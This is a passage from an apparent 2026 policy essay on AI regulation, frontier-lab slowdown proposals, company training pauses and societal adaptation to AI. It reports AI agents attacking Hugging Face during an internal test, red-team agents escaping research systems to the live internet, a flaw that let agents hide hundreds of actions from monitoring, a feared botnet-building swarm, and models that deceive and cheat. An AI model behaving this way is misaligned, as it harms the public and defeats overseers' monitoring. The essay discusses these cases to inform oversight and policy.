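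Even if Congress worked faster, people would still disagree about who should write the rules for AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, opposes overriding state laws for three years because "three years is a lifetime in AI", as Keith reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026). On the same panel, the head of a trade group replied that conflicting state rules would hurt small companies most, though both of them want more oversight of AI.

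Some governments have decided against binding rules. In November Trump told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes any form of strict regulation of AI, according to Excélsior's *Trump afirma que EU se opone a "cualquier forma de regulación estricta"*. His vice president had said on the day of the industry accord that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them, as Robles reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026). The administration can act quickly when it wants to. In December 2025 it set up a team of government lawyers to challenge state AI laws, and on the day of the accord Trump ordered federal agencies to start writing "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

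Premise 5 is that governments adjust over years or decades, which is true of some governments and some rules. But when a government could act and chooses not to, better procedures won't help people who want stricter rules, though an election might. In an exit poll after the November midterms, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so they would still need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

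### Laws passed within weeks

Legislatures and regulators can move fast in a crisis. Congress passed a $700 billion bank rescue on 3 October 2008, 18 days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, even though the House had rejected the plan four days earlier. In March 2020, Congress passed about $2.2 trillion of pandemic relief 16 days after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic. Britain's regulator approved a Covid vaccine less than eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome.

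In both crises most politicians could see the emergency, and they responded mainly with money, which governments already know how to distribute. Reforms to prevent another crisis took much longer. Congress passed its main banking reform in July 2010. Regulators took until December 2013 to write one of its best-known rules, which limits banks' trading on their own account, and banks had until July 2015 to comply, almost seven years after Lehman failed. If AI agents shut down a hundred hospitals in one week, Congress could probably pay for repairs within a month, but a sound system for testing models could take years unless someone had designed it beforehand.

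Governments also don't always need a new law. Existing law covers fraud, negligence and breach of contract whether or not someone uses AI. If an AI system deletes a hospital's records, the hospital can sue the company that sold the system. Crowell & Moring writes that private plaintiffs, state attorneys general and federal regulators are becoming more aggressive about AI. New York's attorney general announced a unit for AI cases in November. Even the voluntary accord might matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) points out that such promises can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, including for companies that never signed. But lawsuits mostly come after the damage, and they are of little use against a criminal gang abroad.

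Legislatures can also give an agency the power to write detailed rules. On 16 November the Commerce Department used such a power, without a vote in Congress, to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. New York's law leaves some details to the office that will oversee it. The office currently asks for summaries of certain risk assessments every three months, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. If that is not often enough, the office may be able to change the schedule without a new bill. But agencies can loosen rules just as quickly. Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 advanced chips for Chinese buyers by May, although none had shipped.

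### What early rules can cost

Kevin Frazier, who runs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, thinks many states are already legislating too early. In *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults* (2026), he gives the example of legislators in Utah and Washington who want AI companions to remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to a machine. Nobody knows whether this helps, and people who see the same notice all day may start to ignore important ones. He wants such laws to require data collection on whether they work, and to expire after a set time unless legislators renew them. The laws would then come up for review even if nobody campaigned to change them, but companies would also get a regular chance to lobby against a rule that works.

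Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before its main duties took effect. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the new version mainly requires companies to notify people, and that a privacy group complains it drops many important safety and testing requirements. Those who thought the original was premature can call this a correction, and its supporters can blame the lawsuits against it by Musk's xAI and the federal government. The original law produced no results that could show who is right.

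Rules based on computing power go out of date predictably. New York's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today will need only 10²⁵ in about two years, and its developer would then fall outside the law. The newest models will probably still be above the threshold, since companies keep using more computing power. But the law would not cover later models that match today's best with less computing power, including open-weight ones. Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ would delay this by only about two years, so the yearly review in its draft matters more than the threshold.

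## Slowing AI or speeding up adaptation

How far a government or a hospital falls behind depends on how fast AI improves and how fast the institution responds. The gap narrows if AI companies slow down or everyone else adapts faster. A slowdown needs agreement among perhaps half a dozen companies and at least two governments, but it gives people more time to deal with every danger, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Faster adaptation needs no such agreement, but thousands of organisations have to do it, usually for one danger at a time.

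### The campaign to pace the frontier

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that the world should have the option to slow or briefly pause AI development, so that "societal structures" and safety research could keep up. Scientific American noted that the company gave few details beyond a loose comparison with treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger manton (2026) found the idea convenient for a company that would keep taking in billions in revenue during a pause.

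On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), the signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They didn't ask for a slowdown itself. Mowshowitz argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* for building these tools early, because companies and governments that wait until they need them may be unable to coordinate.

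Amodei asked for an actual slowdown on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps:

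- Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with the government's help where competition law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify that they comply.

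He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reaches critical levels of capability.

Altman told a podcast in July that companies might have to pace AI to give society time "to harden", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In September, he endorsed Amodei's call and supported access for independent evaluators, Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reported. Hassabis told Bloomberg in January that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country joined it. Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, ETV Bharat reported, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

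On 30 November Amodei turned his plan into a proposal for a federal law. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls a complete stop infeasible and undesirable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) lists his five principles. Companies would have to assess a model's risks, submit it to outside tests and audits, admit embedded evaluators, and wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Officials could stop the training or use of any model whose safeguards don't match its abilities. His June proposal concentrated on a model's release. The new one also covers training and internal use, which matters because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test.

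Altman and Brockman proposed their limits on superintelligence the same day. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI wants the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

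OpenAI suggested measuring capability partly by perplexity, which it calls its closest approximation of a model's IQ. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives a one-in-four chance to the word that comes next, its perplexity is 4, while a perfect predictor would score 1. Companies can compare their models this way only if they all use the same text. Perplexity is also an odd measure of how far AI exceeds people, because Redwood Research found in 2022 that even small language models already predicted text better than humans.

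### What the companies paused

| Company | What it paused or delayed in 2026 | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Part of the training of its latest models | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Its riskier training environments | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
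| Anthropic, November | The start of pre-training for its next model | At least six weeks, until January 2027 |

The summer entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. OpenAI used its September pause to have teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying agents found unknown flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws before resuming training.

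The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research had also found weaknesses at OpenAI in a pilot review. Agents could have used one weakness to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic postponed pre-training, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that no security incident prompted the delay. The company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. It has also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*.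 Smaller research projects continue, and Amodei admitted that they will make up for part of the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

Customers would hardly have noticed any of this. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in early September, days after its summer hold ended, and released GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks after the September pause. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei called for a slowdown. But models reach the public months after their training begins, so Anthropic's delay should affect releases in 2027 rather than last autumn's.

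### How much time a slowdown gains

If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by 6% in 11 days and by 27% in six weeks. That is the most these two delays could have held AI back. To gain a year, companies would have to slow down for much longer. If AI is *N* months from a critical level and companies cut their pace to a fraction *k*, it gets there after *N/k* months instead. The pace they need therefore depends on when they start:

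| Critical level at the present pace | Pace that gains one year | Pace that gains two years |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months away | one third | one fifth |
| 12 months away | half | one third |
| 24 months away | two thirds | half |

Amodei thinks the swarm could be 6 to 12 months away. Delaying it by a year would mean slowing progress to between a third and a half of its current rate, and no company has announced anything close to that. However, METR found that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace since 2025, so halving it would only bring back the speed of two years ago.

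The proposed waiting period works differently. Suppose the next model takes 130 days of research with the old model's help, and researchers keep using the old one while they wait. The table shows how many days they need in total:

| The new model speeds up research | No wait | 14 days | 75 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 100 | 103 | 117 |
| 2 times | 65 | 72 | 103 |
| 10 times | 13 | 26 | 81 |

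The wait slows progress only a little while AI just helps researchers, as it does today, but a lot once AI could produce its own successor in two weeks. That makes it a sensible limit on runaway self-improvement. Anthropic is trying the 14-day wait, during which it may still use the new model for safety and security research. A company could try to evade a legally required wait by improving its models in many steps, each too small to trigger it.

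### Rivals, China and lost cures

Axios compared the laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic can win OpenAI's customers by carrying on if OpenAI slows down, and loses customers by slowing down if OpenAI carries on. Whatever the other does, each company does better by carrying on, even if both would prefer that both slow down. The short pauses of 2026 don't refute this, since a company loses much less by pausing for 11 days than for a year.

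Amodei relies partly on a "Race to the Top", in which one company adopts a good practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic. The strategy seems to have worked at least once, when OpenAI matched the promise to admit evaluators. But Amodei concedes that it works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, therefore thinks Anthropic encourages its rivals both to adopt better safety practices and to develop AI faster.

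Amodei wants a law because voluntary measures don't bind everyone. According to UA.News, Anthropic's stock market listing, which raised $81.3 billion, took place on 19 November, 11 days before his essay. Some readers may suspect a commercial motive, since a law that slows every company could protect the leader. It would protect the leader less if it applied only to companies at or near the frontier, as he proposes, because smaller rivals could keep catching up.

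#### Checking that companies comply

A promise to slow down means little if nobody can check whether it is being kept. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* explains that the evaluators would have access to a company's offices, systems and internal risk assessments, and could publish their findings subject to limited restrictions. METR's heavily redacted report on Anthropic showed that the restrictions have been considerable. Mowshowitz writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given the full access it promised, because both have intellectual property to protect.

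Bank supervisors can legally demand documents, whereas METR depends on the companies' invitation. A legal right of access would remove much of that weakness. Mowshowitz is less hopeful about compulsory risk reports, which he thinks an unwilling company could easily game. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety document for California's law and another for its own policy. Still, outsiders found a way to hide hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors, which no public benchmark would have revealed.

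#### If China carries on

The best objection to an American slowdown is that China could soon catch up. In mid-2026, the best open-weight models, several of them Chinese, were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, China would catch up in 8 to 14 months, which is at most slightly longer than the year Amodei hopes to gain.

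It assumes, though, that Chinese companies would keep up their pace without new American models to learn from. In *America First*, mtslive argues that only one country can currently produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Amodei would also restrict chip exports, which slows China directly. Mowshowitz thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei believes, and wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. The American and Chinese governments have set up a hotline for AI incidents, which is useful but far from an agreement on a verifiable limit on training.

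#### What a delay costs

A slowdown would also delay medicines. Amodei takes this seriously, since his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to six million more deaths, or fewer if slow drug approvals would have held up the cures anyway. If we count only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone by more than 0.07 percentage points (6 million out of 8.2 billion). Christiano, who puts the risk of an AI takeover far above that, would presumably accept the delay if a year of safety work reduced that risk much. Someone who thinks language models will never reach human level would see no safety benefit to weigh against the six million deaths.

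Whether the extra time reduces the risk depends on how people use it. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying AI's dangers was like learning human psychology from bacteria. Today's models do deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens and test ways to prevent it. NDTV Profit lists his four priorities for the time gained: running AI laboratories more carefully, training models to behave as intended, learning what happens inside them, and testing them better. These are all jobs for AI companies. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* adds better security around biological laboratories, which people outside the AI industry would have to provide.

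### Avoid, defend, remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues offer a way to organise that work. They assume that a capability exists and has spread, and ask how society can reduce the harm it does. Society can avoid harmful uses by making attempts less likely, defend against the attempts that still occur, and remedy the damage when one succeeds. They apply this framework to election manipulation, cyberterrorism and loss of control to AI decision-makers.

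Suppose a gang copies bank customers' voices from online videos, phones the bank and asks it to transfer £20,000 each time. If the gang makes 1,000 calls a year and 5% succeed, it steals £1 million.

- To avoid calls, police prosecute more gangs and banks make it harder to open the false accounts that receive the money. The number of calls falls to 500.
- To defend against the rest, the bank stops treating a familiar voice as proof of identity and rings the customer back on the number it has on file. Success falls to 1%, so the gang steals £100,000.
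- To remedy the damage, the bank freezes the receiving accounts quickly and recovers half of that.

The loss has fallen to £50,000, but it returns to £1 million if cheaper AI lets gangs call 20 times as often. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe adaptation as a cycle of assessing risks, developing responses and putting them in place. It also helps to choose defences that don't weaken as AI improves. Software that recognises fake voices will probably need replacing with every new generation of voice models, whereas ringing the customer back works however good the imitation is.

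If only one bank does this, the gang may target another bank. Rules can make every bank act. Since October 2024, Britain has required banks to refund up to £85,000 to most people whom fraudsters trick into sending money. The sending and receiving banks each pay half, so both have a reason to stop the payment.

Early access to new models helps with all of this. If a bank's fraud team gets a new voice model three months before the public does, it can find out which of its checks the model defeats. Software companies had a similar chance with Mythos Preview. But early access is of little use to a bank that can't change its procedures in that time.

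Adaptation has two serious limits. Some harms, such as deaths in an engineered epidemic, have no remedy, so society can only try to avoid them or defend against them. The cost of adapting also tends to fall on banks, hospitals and the public instead of on the companies that built the AI. Amodei's proposal to keep AI companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every regulation, would shift some of that cost back to them.

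### Support for workers

Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that in July more than 200 economists and prominent figures in AI called for action on the disruption AI may cause. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim that AI would probably displace 10% of jobs within ten years.

In his June essay, Amodei put better measurement first because governments have job data that AI companies lack. A statistical office could publish employment by age and occupation every month, as the Stanford researchers did with payroll records, without waiting for agreement on what caused a change.

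Wage insurance pays people part of what they lose by taking a worse-paid job. If a claims clerk who earned $50,000 finds work at $36,000, a scheme that covers half the difference pays her $7,000 a year for a limited time. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied an American scheme for older workers who had lost their jobs to trade. Those who qualified returned to work sooner, and the scheme paid for itself. But wage insurance doesn't help graduates who can't find a first job, or people in towns without other jobs.

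Amodei also proposes tax incentives for employers who keep their staff. He is willing to accept that some of that money would be wasted on employers who never planned layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, he would consider a universal basic income paid for by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. He expects fast growth to provide the revenue. That could work in the United States, but a country whose clerks lose their jobs to American software might have far less AI profit to tax.

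### Rules that wait for a trigger

Legislators can agree on a response in advance and have it take effect automatically when a measurement reaches a chosen level. American unemployment insurance has worked this way since the 1970s, with benefits lasting longer in states where unemployment passes a set rate. Anthropic's plan for job losses, OpenAI's proposed limits and Amodei's fifth principle all use the same idea.

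A rule passed in advance can take effect soon after its trigger is met. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it would grow 1.7-fold during a three-month wait for such a rule to apply, compared with 512-fold during the three years a new law might take. Opponents may also find such a rule easier to accept, because it will never apply if they are right about AI.

Measurements can fail, however. METR's tasks and the AI Security Institute's both became too easy just as models became capable enough to be of interest, and a trigger based on either could have stopped working. Companies may also choose wording that places them below a threshold, as Anthropic did with its "not yet by a factor of 2". An outside body should therefore do the measuring, and any one of several indicators should be enough to trigger the rule. False alarms will happen, so the first response should impose little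 burden and be easy to reverse, such as an audit or a waiting period.

### Why each remedy needs the other

Slowing AI only delays the problem unless people use the extra time to adapt. Another year would not have protected the neglected systems that AI agents broke into in autumn 2026 unless somebody had used it to check those systems and make their owners act.

Slowing only the leading companies could even leave defenders with less warning. Suppose a dangerous ability would appear at the frontier in six months and in open-weight models in twelve, giving defenders an adaptation buffer of six months. If the leading companies slow down and reach it in nine months, while open-weight developers keep to their schedule, the buffer shrinks to three. It stays at six only if those developers depend on the frontier and are delayed just as long. Otherwise, to have six months to prepare, defenders would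 have to start before they had seen the ability in any model.

Society can adapt only so fast. An engineer can write a security fix in an afternoon with AI's help, but Britain's national cyber shield may take five years and a retraining course two. Suppose the bank can stop accepting voices as proof of identity next week but needs 18 months to replace its payment system with one that can hold suspicious transfers. If capable voice agents are due in a year, the new system will be six months late. Slowing AI progress to two thirds of its present pace would close that gap if the bank orders the new system now.
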